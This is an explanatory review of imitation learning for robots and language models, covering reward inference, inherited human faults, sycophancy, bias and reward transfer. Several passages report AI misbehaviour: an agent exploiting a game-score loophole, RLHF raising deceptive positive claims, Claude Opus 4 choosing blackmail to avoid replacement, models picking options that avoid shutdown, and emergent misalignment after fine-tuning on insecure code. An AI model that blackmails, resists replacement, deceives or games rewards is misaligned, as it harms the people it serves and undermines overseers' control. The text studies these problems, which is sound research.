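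Robot builders now often condition policies on a judgment of each action instead of the final result. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) trains one network to predict how many steps remain until a task is finished. If it predicts 30 remaining steps, and ten steps later it predicts 15, the robot is five steps ahead of the first prediction. This difference is called the *advantage*. A second network, the policy, trains on all the demonstrations, human corrections and robot attempts, with a label for whether the advantage was high or low. At run time, it receives the "high" label. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. *ALIGN* (2026) predicts the label without first computing a score.

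Amin and colleagues' method is less clearly imitation, and they call it reinforcement learning. The policy still learns by predicting recorded actions, as in cloning, but a score based on success and failure determines which actions it will reproduce, and many of those actions did not come from people.

### Following a ranking past its best example

A ranking of demonstrations can show what makes one better than another, even if none of them is good. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) uses this in a method called T-REX. The method fits a reward to pairs of ranked runs with the Bradley-Terry formula, so that higher-ranked runs get higher total reward, and then trains a policy on that reward by reinforcement learning. If faster deliveries always ranked higher in the record, the learned reward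 should also favor a delivery faster than any in it.

The demonstrations in T-REX's main Atari tests came from partly trained game-playing programs and were ranked by true score. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games. The table shows five of them.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q∗bert | 800 | 32,346 |
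| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |

These results are the best of three training runs, so they overstate the method's typical performance. When online workers ranked the videos, they put between 63 and 88 percent of pairs in the right order, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. With demonstrations from human novices and true rankings, it beat the best player in three of five games.

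D-REX removes the need for a person to rank demonstrations. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, clone the demonstrator and then make the clone act at random for varying fractions of the time. They assume that more randomness means worse performance, so they rank the clone's attempts by the amount of noise and apply T-REX to that ranking. The resulting agent beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that performance may not decline steadily with noise in more complex tasks.

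In the same paper, Brown, Goo and Niekum give a condition that guarantees the trained policy will outperform the demonstrator. The demonstrator's total reward must fall short of the best possible total by more than 2ε/(1 − γ) plus a term for how far the trained policy's behavior is from optimal. ε is the largest error in the learned reward at any state, and γ is the discount factor. If γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, then 2ε/(1 − γ) is 2 points, out of a possible 100 if each step can earn up to 1. So a poor demonstrator is easier to beat, and a small error in the reward matters more on long tasks.

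T-REX and D-REX infer a reward and optimize it rather than copy behavior, so they would keep changing a policy that already behaved exactly like the demonstrator. They also have the risks of value learning. The score of zero in Hero probably resulted from a reward that extrapolated badly. In Q∗bert, T-REX learned to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge, which no demonstration contained, and D-REX exploited a known loophole worth almost unlimited points. Both strategies succeed by the game's score, but they might not satisfy a person who wanted the game played normally.

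### Good enough on every count

Shah and colleagues aim for a smaller improvement. They start from the idea of *satisficing*, which is that people often settle for behavior they find acceptable instead of looking for the best. Their method, MinSubFI, compares the learner's run with a demonstration on each of several costs, such as minutes and busy crossings, and adds up the penalties

max(0, α · (learner's cost − demonstrator's cost) + 1)

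where α sets the margin by which the learner must win. With α = 1, a delivery that takes 18 minutes and one crossing has no penalty against a person's 20 minutes and two crossings. One that takes 25 minutes and no crossings has a penalty of 6. A run with no penalty is better than the demonstration for any positive weights on the two costs, so nobody has to infer how the person trades one against the other. For a fixed margin, training also has nothing left to gain once the learner is ahead on every cost, whereas a reward maximizer would keep going.

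In a task where a cart balances a pole, T-REX kept the pole up almost perfectly but moved the cart sideways much more than the demonstrators did, which the demonstrators might not have accepted. On a simulated moon landing, the main version of MinSubFI scored 193 on average, against 173 for the human demonstrators, −75 for cloning and −569 for T-REX. Four other versions scored below the humans, and on a hopping task a version of T-REX did better than all of them. MinSubFI also depends on reinforcement learning and, in its basic form, on someone listing the costs that matter. A cost missing from the list can get worse without any penalty.

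## Which human faults does an imitator inherit?

Plain cloning gives a model no signal about which of its demonstrators' habits are bad, so the model learns faults that many people share. Suppose 80 of every 100 web pages about broken mirrors warn of seven years' bad luck, and the other 20 say nothing will happen. A model's average log loss on these pages is lowest when it gives the superstition a probability of 80%.

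| Probability of the superstition | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 5% | 2.41 |

A model that nearly always corrects the superstition has almost five times the loss of one that repeats it as often as people do. More data and a bigger network only bring the model closer to the human rate of 80 percent. At low temperature it repeats the superstition every time, because sampling then favors the most common answer. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call this kind of answer an *imitative falsehood* in *TruthfulQA*. Unlike a model that invents a birth year because it lacks the fact, a model can repeat a superstition even if it has also learned the truth.

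### A test built from misconceptions

Lin and colleagues wrote 817 short questions that some people answer wrongly, in 38 categories such as health, law and conspiracy theories. Human judges marked each model answer as true or false, and separately as informative or not. "No comment" counted as true but uninformative. The table gives the percentages for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

| GPT-3 model | True | Informative | Both |
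|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 37.0 | 72.7 | 14.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9 | 86.3 | 19.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6 | 95.5 | 19.3 |
| 175 billion | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |
| 175 billion, with a "helpful" prompt | 58.1 | 63.3 | 21.4 |

A person with internet access gave true answers 94 percent of the time, and answers that were both true and informative 87 percent of the time. Among the models, the larger ones were less truthful, but the last column shows that they did not give fewer answers that were both true and informative. Mostly, they gave false answers where the smaller models gave vague ones. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model wrote "You smash a mirror", and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

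The choice of questions exaggerates the decline. Lin and colleagues tested 437 of them on the largest GPT-3 and dropped any that it consistently got right. On the other 380, the average truth score still fell from 0.378 for the smallest model to 0.258 for the third smallest, but rose to 0.284 for the largest. Two checks suggest that imitation was still a cause of the decline. In another family of models, which was not used to choose the questions, the share of true answers fell from 43.6 to 26.8 percent as model size increased. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones.

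Lin and colleagues later added results in which several newer model families improved with size on a multiple-choice version of the test. Anthropic's model did so only after it was trained to act as if it had been given a prompt encouraging honest answers. Without that training, its larger versions again did worse.

### How much does later training remove?

Comparing a pretrained model with its later versions helps to separate the effects of imitating web text from those of later training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) made such comparisons in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, using models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and TruthfulQA questions with at most four options.

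| Model | Pretrained | After later training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 41% | 58% |
| Mistral | 39% | 54% |
| OLMo-2 | 38% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 | 62% | 68% |

For Llama-3.1, later training removed 17 of 59 points of error, but this doesn't always help. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024), an earlier comparison, reports that truthfulness fell by an average of 25 percent over the whole process of reinforcement learning from human feedback, and that supervised fine-tuning caused most of the drop. Supervised fine-tuning is itself imitation, so the result depends on whose answers the model copies.

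Current TruthfulQA scores are hard to interpret. The strongest models come close to the human baseline on a newer two-option version, but Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, reached 68.9 percent on that version with a simple classifier that never saw the questions. It used only features such as answer length and the number of negations, since true answers to questions about myths often contain a "no". *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) also notes evidence that the test has leaked into training data, so a high score may partly reflect familiarity with the test.

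Later training probably changes what models assert more than what they know. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives average scores on multiple-choice exams of 73.7 percent for the pretrained model and 74.0 percent after reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) tested Llama-3.1 on factual questions. The pretrained model answered 30 percent correctly, a fine-tuned version 29 percent and a version trained by reinforcement learning 46 percent. Reinforcement learning didn't help on a much harder set of questions (5.4 percent before and 4.7 after), which suggests that the gain on the easier set came from helping the model recall facts it already had.

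A model may go along with a user's mistake even when it can recognize the mistake. *MedRedFlag* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on real health questions that contained false assumptions. GPT-5 addressed the assumption in 88 percent of its answers but accommodated it in 73 percent, so at least 61 percent of the answers did both.

Yao and colleagues trace two versions of this habit to different stages of training. When they put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before a question, every pretrained model shifted toward B, and shifted more if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. People defer to experts in their writing too, so this version looks inherited. But when the researchers objected after the model had answered, with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while every later version changed its answer more often.

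### Bias is in the proportions

Social bias can enter a model even if every page it learns from is unobjectionable. Suppose 70 of 100 stories about a surgeon use "he". A model that copies them perfectly will write "he" 70 percent of the time. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 exaggerates the writers' habit, raising the share to 84 percent, and the share approaches 100 percent as the temperature nears zero.

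Lin and colleagues point out that openly offensive language has the same origin as imitative falsehoods, because an offensive sentence may be more probable in the training text than an inoffensive alternative. Later training doesn't guarantee that a model will be unbiased either. *More RLHF, More Trust?* compared models before and after such training and found that supervised fine-tuning contributed most to the change in bias, as it did for truthfulness.

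### Deception, and the goals behind it

Text also records people lying, threatening and covering things up, but much of a model's deception can come from later training. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how often a model made a positive claim when the truth was unknown or negative. Reinforcement learning from human feedback raised the rate from 20.9 to 84.5 percent when the truth was unknown, and from 11.8 to 67.9 percent when it was negative. The earlier training therefore accounts for at most about a quarter of the final rate in the first case and a sixth in the second.

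Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that imitation can pass on something deeper than bad habits. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who write have goals, and what they write depends on those goals. Predicting them well therefore requires a model to represent goals, including ones the text never mentions.
2. The model learns every kind of writer, and the prompt determines which kind it imitates.
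3. Some goals, such as staying alive and gaining power, help with almost any other goal, so they turn up in writers of all sorts.
4. Some prompt will therefore evoke a character who resists being switched off and is willing to deceive. Developers cannot test every prompt in advance, and users have repeatedly found ones that defeat a model's training.

The first two steps follow from how a language model mixes the writers it learned from. The fourth is harder to assess, because a model's ability to imitate a schemer is weak evidence of how often it will do so in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues' concern doesn't depend on this happening often. They worry that even ordinary human self-interest could do serious harm in systems that work faster than people and run as many copies.

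A test from May 2025 is the best-known example of such behavior. As Fortune (2025) describes it, Anthropic placed its model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company, where it learned from emails that another system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Its only real options were to accept replacement or attempt blackmail, and in most runs it chose blackmail.

A year later, Anthropic blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. It said its post-training at the time "wasn't making it worse—but it also wasn't making it ..." (Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*). In the simplest reading, from The Next Web (2026), the test resembled a familiar kind of story and the model continued it, with no goal of its own. Even so, a model with access to real email could still send the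 threat.

### Does text about AI change how AI behaves?

Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but it is difficult to trace one model's behavior to its source. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the general idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varying only the text about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text after a blocklist removed most discussion of AI. Two more received the ordinary text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and well for the other.

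The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two options, including a bad one that served goals such as avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios drawn from articles but not those drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option.

| Training text | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
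|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would give 50 percent, so the model trained on ordinary text favored the good option only weakly. Adding good stories had a large effect that carried over to new scenarios, while the effect of adding bad stories was small and did not carry over. After further fine-tuning and preference training, the model with added bad stories chose the bad option less often than the model trained on ordinary text, perhaps because it had learned to recognize the behavior that later training discouraged. However, adding bad stories only near the end of pretraining caused a lasting increase in how often the model chose the bad option.

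The benefit of the good stories lasted too. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the fully trained model chose the bad option 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in an office. Still, this is good evidence that a model learns how an AI behaves partly from the text it is trained on.

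### A bad character from a narrow lesson

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write code with hidden security holes, and the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives their rates of harmful answers as 20 percent on eight selected questions and 6 percent on a set of 48 fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course.

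A model that imitates a mixture of writers would behave this way. A medical phrase makes it more likely that the writer is a doctor, and code that secretly harms its user makes it more likely that the writer is malicious. If the code is meant for a course, there is an innocent reason for its flaws.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this account. It found a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that existed before fine-tuning and that four unrelated kinds of bad training data all affected. Removing those directions during fine-tuning cut the share of harmful answers from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding them to a model that had never seen the bad data raised the share to as much as 45.4 percent.

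Other results fit less well with the idea that a model inherits a villainous character from human writing. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced the relevant features to human-written documents. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did. Misalignment may require training on examples of the *assistant* behaving badly, not just on text about people who do.

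In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one model on six kinds of bad data. Some of the resulting versions described themselves as misaligned, while others behaved harmfully but described themselves as aligned, which is odd if they had all adopted one coherent bad character. Training data may not need to be malicious to cause bad behavior. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) builds on an earlier finding that even training on mathematics problems with invalid solutions makes a model more inclined to "evil" behavior.

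### Filtering, labeling and choosing whom to copy

Suppose a reviewer checks the 100 pages about broken mirrors, approving 90 percent of the true ones and, by mistake, 10 percent of the false ones. That leaves 18 true pages and 8 false ones. A model trained only on the approved pages gives the true answer 69 percent of the time, up from 20 percent without the review, but it doesn't learn whatever else the 74 rejected pages contained.

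As in outcome conditioning, the developer can instead keep every page, mark each one "approved" or "rejected", and ask for approved text at run time. The model again gives the true answer 69 percent of the time. But the faults remain in the model, and it gives the superstition 97 percent of the time when a prompt resembles rejected text.

Tice and colleagues filtered pretraining text with a blocklist, which flagged 9.3 percent of it. Filtering lowered bad choices from 45 to 31 percent, and the average score on seven capability tests fell by only a point. Adding good examples worked much better. The researchers suggest that a filtered model has learned little about what can go wrong, whereas many of the good examples are stories in which an AI considers a harmful action and rejects it.

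**Labeling.** The "helpful" prompt in TruthfulQA is a crude label applied at run time. It raised the share of true answers from 20.4 to 58.1 percent, mostly by making the model more noncommittal, since the share of answers that were both true and informative rose by only about 3 points. A "harmful" prompt lowered the share of true answers to 12.5 percent.

*Inoculation prompting* labels bad examples during fine-tuning by pairing them with an instruction to produce them, so that the model connects the behavior with the instruction. *Knowingly Wrong* cites a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues in which inoculation hid emergent misalignment from general tests, but the misalignment reappeared when prompts resembled the original training. Diluting the bad data and fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards had the same weakness.

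The good stories in the experiment by Tice and colleagues gave the model a better example to copy, but lowered its scores on capability tests by 2 to 4 points. Most of the benefit remained when the stories appeared only in the last 1 percent of base training, so a developer could add them to an existing model.

Better examples don't always make a better imitator. *Olmo 3* reports two ways of training a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone made the model worse on every task tested, while training it to favor the preferred answer over the rejected one improved it, so the contrast held information that the good answers alone lacked. Anthropic likewise found that demonstrations of good behavior were not enough to fix the blackmail problem, and that teaching Claude why behavior like blackmail is wrong worked better. Later versions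 no longer blackmailed anyone in the company's tests, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives*.

A model without human faults is also a less accurate model of people. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) asked language models, including four recent Claude models, to answer survey questions about motives as 200 different people. The answers contained too little malice and too much virtue, which is a problem for anyone who uses such models to predict how people will behave.

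## When circumstances change, is it better to have copied the behavior or inferred the reward?

Even a perfect demonstrator shows only what to do under the conditions of the demonstration. If a road closes or a robot gets new legs, the same actions may no longer work. The classic argument for inferring a reward goes back to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) summarizes it as the idea that a reward, rather than a policy, is the most succinct and transferable description of a task.

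### A closed road and a toll bridge

Suppose the person always turned right at the bakery into Mill Lane, the quickest way to the house, and the city then closes Mill Lane. The cloned policy still turns right at the bakery, into the barrier, because that is what it learned to do. A robot that has inferred a penalty of 1 point per minute, and has an up-to-date map, plans another route. It needs no new demonstrations, because the closure didn't change what the person wanted.

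But the same ten routes also fit a person who loses 40 points for every toll.

| Route | Score if only minutes count | Score if tolls count too |
|---|---|---|
| Mill Lane, 12 minutes (now closed) | −12 | −12 |
| Toll bridge, 15 minutes | −15 | −55 |
| Ring road, 30 minutes | −30 | −30 |

Mill Lane was the best route under both rewards, so nothing in the record favors either one. Once Mill Lane closes, the robot takes the bridge under the first reward and the ring road under the second. If it guesses the wrong reward, it loses 25 points if the person minds tolls and 15 if not.

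Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing methods by how they handle this choice. Many pick one reward that fits, which may not be the right one. Cautious methods pick the route with the smallest worst-case loss. Here that is the ring road, which can lose at most 15 points, compared with 25 for the bridge. Others minimize the average loss over all the rewards that fit. This also favors the ring road if the two rewards are equally likely, but it favors the bridge if the first is twice as likely as the second. Lazzati and Metelli prefer averaging, though they show that even an apparently neutral weighting of rewards can favor some policies over others.

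### Why behavior does not settle the reward

More demonstrations on the same map would not remove all of the ambiguity. Attach any number Φ(s) to each place s, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is *potential shaping*, the general form of the bonus for getting closer to the house. Over a run, each added term cancels part of the next:

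Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀)

The total depends only on the starting place, provided Φ is zero at the destination. Every route from the depot therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the best route doesn't change.

The cancellation can fail when the world changes. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) describes rewards that attach the bonus to an action instead of to where the action leads. Suppose the robot takes a minute and loses 1 point for every block it travels, and gains 1 point for each block it moves closer to the house. At the school, five blocks away, "straight on" then scores −1 + 1 = 0, while a step away from the house scores −2.

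Now the street ahead closes. If the robot tries to go straight, it stays where it is, but the learned reward still gives that action 0. The detour, one block back and then six blocks to the house, scores −2 in total, so the robot does best by pushing against the barrier forever. Under the true reward, each failed attempt would score −1 and the detour −7. With an inferred reward of this kind, the robot makes the same mistake as the clone.

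Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove how general the problem is. Suppose a person chooses with some randomness but favors better actions in one of two standard ways, and the system correctly models how those choices depend on reward. The ambiguity is then harmless in the original environment, because all the rewards that fit the person's behavior rank policies in the same order. But if the effects of actions change at all, some of these rewards differ from each other as much as the paper's measure allows.

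A tiny change in circumstances can matter a lot. Suppose a turn on an icy corner leaves the robot in its lane 90 percent of the time and on the verge 10 percent. One reward gives 1 point for either result. Another gives 101 points for the lane and −899 for the verge. Both average 1 point, so they explain the same behavior. If worn tires lower the chance of staying in the lane to 89 percent, the first reward still averages 1 point, but the second averages −9. Larger numbers could make this gap arbitrarily wide.

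A change in discounting has a similar effect. If a reward contains shaping for a discount of γ₁ and a planner uses γ₂, the added terms leave a remainder:

(γ₁ − γ₂) · Σ γ₂ᵗ Φ(sₜ₊₁)

Φ can be arbitrarily large, so the remainder can outweigh the true reward even when the two discounts are nearly equal. The only exception is a world where actions never affect what happens next.

These theorems show that demonstrations from one environment cannot guarantee transfer. A typical inferred reward may still transfer well, because an algorithm that prefers small or simple rewards would be very unlikely to infer 101 and −899.

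### Demonstrations from more than one world

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour reach a more hopeful result by limiting the size of the rewards and letting them depend only on the state and action. Data from one demonstrator is then enough to infer a reward that transfers approximately to environments close to the original. The guarantee weakens as the permitted rewards get larger, so it doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate.

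Two demonstrators can be enough to learn a reward that transfers to any environment, if they share that reward but act in sufficiently different worlds. In each world, some changes to the reward would leave the demonstrator's behavior the same, so a learner can rule out a false reward unless it fits the behavior in both. Earlier work required only that no change to the reward, apart from adding a constant, be undetectable in both worlds. That works if the learner knows both demonstrators' policies exactly, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that it can fail with a finite number of demonstrations.

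In their counterexample, the demonstrator wants to be in one of two states and not the other. Actions have no effect on the next state in the first world and almost none in the second, so a reward with the sign reversed explains the demonstrator's behavior in both worlds almost perfectly. A planner that uses this reversed reward in a third world, where actions do affect the next state, seeks the state the demonstrator wanted to avoid.

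Their remedy is to measure the difference between the worlds as an angle θ between the sets of reward changes that can't be detected from behavior in each world. The bound on the transfer error is proportional to 1/sin²(θ/2), so it is about 91 times larger at 6 degrees than at 60. In simulated grids where wind pushed the two demonstrators in different directions, stronger wind made the worlds less alike and improved transfer, as the theory predicts.

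In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) have the learner request its next demonstration in whichever environment is expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They tested this on small random worlds with 20 states and 5 actions, using ten training environments and 100 demonstrations. The table gives 100 times the loss in the worst of 1,000 unseen environments. In the "even" sets, all the training environments differed from one another to a similar degree.

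| Method | Even sets | Uneven sets |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred reward, learner chooses environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Inferred reward, environments in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inferred reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Imitation designed for varied environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

With demonstrations from a single environment, cloning transferred better than the inferred reward. In the even sets, varied demonstrations helped far more than the choice between copying and inferring, since an imitator designed for varied environments came close to the best reward learners. It lost that advantage in the uneven sets.

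From a set of 100 random mazes, the learner often chose ones where walls blocked every goal. The demonstrator then wandered at random, which revealed that all the reachable squares were worth the same. Choosing this way, the learner needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as rotation did with 100. But Villin and colleagues assume that the demonstrator is optimal apart from a known amount of randomness, and their experiments covered only worlds small enough to solve exactly.

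### Moved walls and missing legs

Fu and colleagues designed AIRL, the adversarial method mentioned earlier, to separate the reward from the shaping. Its classifier contains the expression

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

where g and h are two learned functions. Ideally, h absorbs the shaping, and the user keeps only g to train a new policy elsewhere. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and a technical condition on how states connect holds.

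"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested this by changing the environment after training. In one test, a wall in a maze was moved so that the path to the goal ran along the right side instead of the left. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. In the other test, a four-legged "ant" learned to run before its two front legs were shrunk and disabled. A policy copied by GAIL scored −58.8 on the altered ant. A new policy trained on AIRL's reward scored 130.3, because the ant learned to turn around and crawl with its hind legs. That was still well below the 315.5 achieved by training on the true reward.

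This comparison is lopsided because the robot given the reward could practice with the new body, while the copied policy had to work immediately. It shows that a reward gives a robot a goal to practice toward, which a policy alone does not, but we can conclude little from it about a robot that has to work without practice.

However, the state-only restriction cut AIRL's score from 1,840 to 892 in an ordinary running task with no change of body. Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the true reward in such tasks usually includes a penalty for large movements, which a function of the state alone cannot express.

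Later tests suggest that transfer is fragile. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that a variant of AIRL failed to relearn running on an altered ant, and suggests that the leg lengths in the original test may have made relearning easier. In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the extracted rewards transferred well when AIRL used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but poorly when it used SAC, another standard algorithm.

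Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also point out in *BC-IRL* that methods such as AIRL tend to give high rewards close to the demonstrated path and low ones everywhere else, so a robot that starts elsewhere gets little guidance. Their method adjusts the reward until a policy trained on it predicts the demonstrator's actions. The policy explores during training, so the reward has to be useful away from the path too.

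A simulated robot arm learned from 100 demonstrations of reaching for points inside a cube with 20-centimeter sides and was then tested on larger cubes. "Reward" refers to a new policy trained in the new setting on the learned reward, and "policy" refers to the old policy tested without retraining.

| Side of the test cube | BC-IRL reward | BC-IRL policy | AIRL reward | Cloned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
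| 25 cm | 100% | 94% | 96% | 86% |
| 40 cm | 100% | 70% | 94% | 56% |
| 55 cm | 76% | 48% | 34% | 35% |

In the largest cube, training on BC-IRL's reward succeeded more than twice as often as cloning, but training on AIRL's reward did no better than cloning despite the extra training. The extra training explains part of BC-IRL's lead, since BC-IRL's own policy reached only 48 percent without it.

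### Rewards on a real map

Route finding is an unusually good case for inferring rewards. A policy must specify a turn for every pair of place and destination, whereas the same reward for each turn works for all destinations. In a town with 1,000 road segments and three possible turns from each, a reward needs 3,000 numbers and a policy needs 3 million. A neural network would compress both, but *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* gives this saving as a reason to learn rewards. Google can also compute the rewards once, store them and answer each request with a fast search, instead of running a policy at every corner.

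The system learned from 110 million trips and had 360 million parameters, most of them corrections for individual road segments. One of these fixed an error in Nottingham, where the map marked a useful road as private because of a gate that is never closed. In the nine cities used for development, hand-designed scores predicted the exact route on 42.7 percent of car trips. A neural network that scored roads by features such as speed limit and surface raised this to 46.3 percent, and adding the individual corrections raised it to 50.3 percent.

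More than half of the improvement therefore came from corrections tied to particular roads, which don't help on a newly opened road. The learned preferences were also partly local, since a model trained in one region predicted routes less well in others. The study compared inferred rewards with one another and with hand-designed scores, but not with cloning, so it shows that inferred rewards work at this scale but not that they work better than cloning.

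### Which mistake is worse?

The case for copying is that a planner can turn a small error in the reward into a large error in behavior. If the inferred penalty for tolls is far too high, the robot may drive for hours to avoid a bridge with a low toll, even though no one in the demonstrations did so. A robot trained to copy behavior tends to make mistakes by taking actions from the demonstrations in the wrong situations.

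The inferred reward will almost certainly be wrong in some way, because people don't choose the way the algorithms assume. Skalse and Abate prove that inference that assumes perfectly optimal behavior is not guaranteed to tolerate any error in that assumption. Inference that uses one common model of noisy choice still ranks policies correctly if the estimate of the noise is wrong, but not if anything else in the model is wrong. Cloning avoids this problem because it makes no assumption about why the person acted.

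Villin and colleagues' experiments include a clear example of the danger. They also used GAIL's score as a reward and optimized it in each new environment, although the score was not designed to describe what the demonstrator wanted. In the uneven sets, the worst-case loss was 96.06, nearly five times that of cloning.

But familiar actions are not always safe. A right turn that used to lead onto a bridge is just as familiar after the bridge has collapsed. Also, most of the transfer tests measured whether the robot succeeded, not how much damage it did when it failed, so they provide little evidence about which kind of failure is worse.

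### One world, many tasks

A planner doesn't have to infer its reward from behavior if something else can judge success. Zhang, Huang and Du (2026), in *World Action Planner*, analyze a robot that faces many tasks in a world that always works the same way. Anything it learns about how objects move helps with every task, whereas a demonstration of one task may be no help with the others. They prove that a planner's loss after K training runs shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, however many tasks there are. For any imitator, some set of tasks exists on which the average loss is at least of order

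min(H, H · |S| · |C| / K)

where H is the horizon, |S| the number of states and |C| the number of tasks.

For a fixed number of tasks, the imitator's bound shrinks faster as K grows, so the planner has an advantage only when there are very many tasks. In the proof, the threshold is around H⁴ · |S| · |A| / ε, where |A| is the number of actions and ε is the acceptable loss. With 10 steps, 20 states, 4 actions and an acceptable loss of 1 point, the threshold is 800,000 tasks, ignoring constant factors. The planner also needs a test of success that works on new tasks. If it has to learn each task's reward separately, it loses its advantage.

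In practice, planning helped with far fewer tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained a video model to predict the effects of a robot arm's movements, and used a general vision-language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, to propose actions and judge the predicted results. They compared this system with π0.5, an imitation-trained model, and with a version of the system that acted without predicting first.

| Test | π0.5 | Planner without predictions | Full planner |
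|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in new positions | 1.7% | 37.7% | 82.0% |
| Two familiar tasks in a row | 9.6% | 42.0% | 72.0% |
| New tasks on a real robot | 0% | 10% | 65% |

When objects moved, the copied policies often reached for the empty space where the target used to be. The full planner's lead over the version without predictions shows that much of its success came from checking results in advance. But the planner still used copying in the test with new positions. It moved the arm close to the object, then handed control to a policy cloned from five demonstrations per task. That policy failed when it did the whole task alone, but it could grasp an object once the planner had brought the arm into a familiar position.

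## What has self-driving shown about imitation on its own?

Researchers have trained neural networks to steer cars since the 1980s. Like the cloned grasping policy, each major system needed more than examples of the task done well.

### Showing a car how to recover

*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) describes a small network that steered a converted Chevy van. Its 1,217 inputs were a video image of 30 by 32 pixels, a coarser image from a laser range finder, and one unit for whether the road was lighter than its surroundings. These fed 29 hidden units and then 45 outputs, each representing a different curve from sharp left to sharp right. The van followed the curve with the strongest output.

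Pomerleau trained the first version of ALVINN on 1,200 computer-generated road images, not on a person's driving. Each image was labeled with the curve that would bring the van to the center of the road seven meters ahead. The network then drove the van 400 meters through a wood at half a meter per second. It had trouble at forks because its strongest output could switch between left and right from one image to the next.

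Pomerleau wanted to train the network on real driving, but saw that it would also have to learn how to get back to the center of the road after a mistake, which good drivers rarely need to do. Having the driver swerve on purpose would provide examples of recovery, but would also teach the network to swerve.

In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau used software to teach a network to steer back when the van was off its line. While a person drove, the software made 14 extra copies of each camera image, shifted sideways in steps of 25 centimeters, so that the van seemed to be up to 1.75 meters off. The software corrected the person's steering direction to suit each shift. After about five minutes of human driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could drive at 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on stretches of road it had never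 seen.

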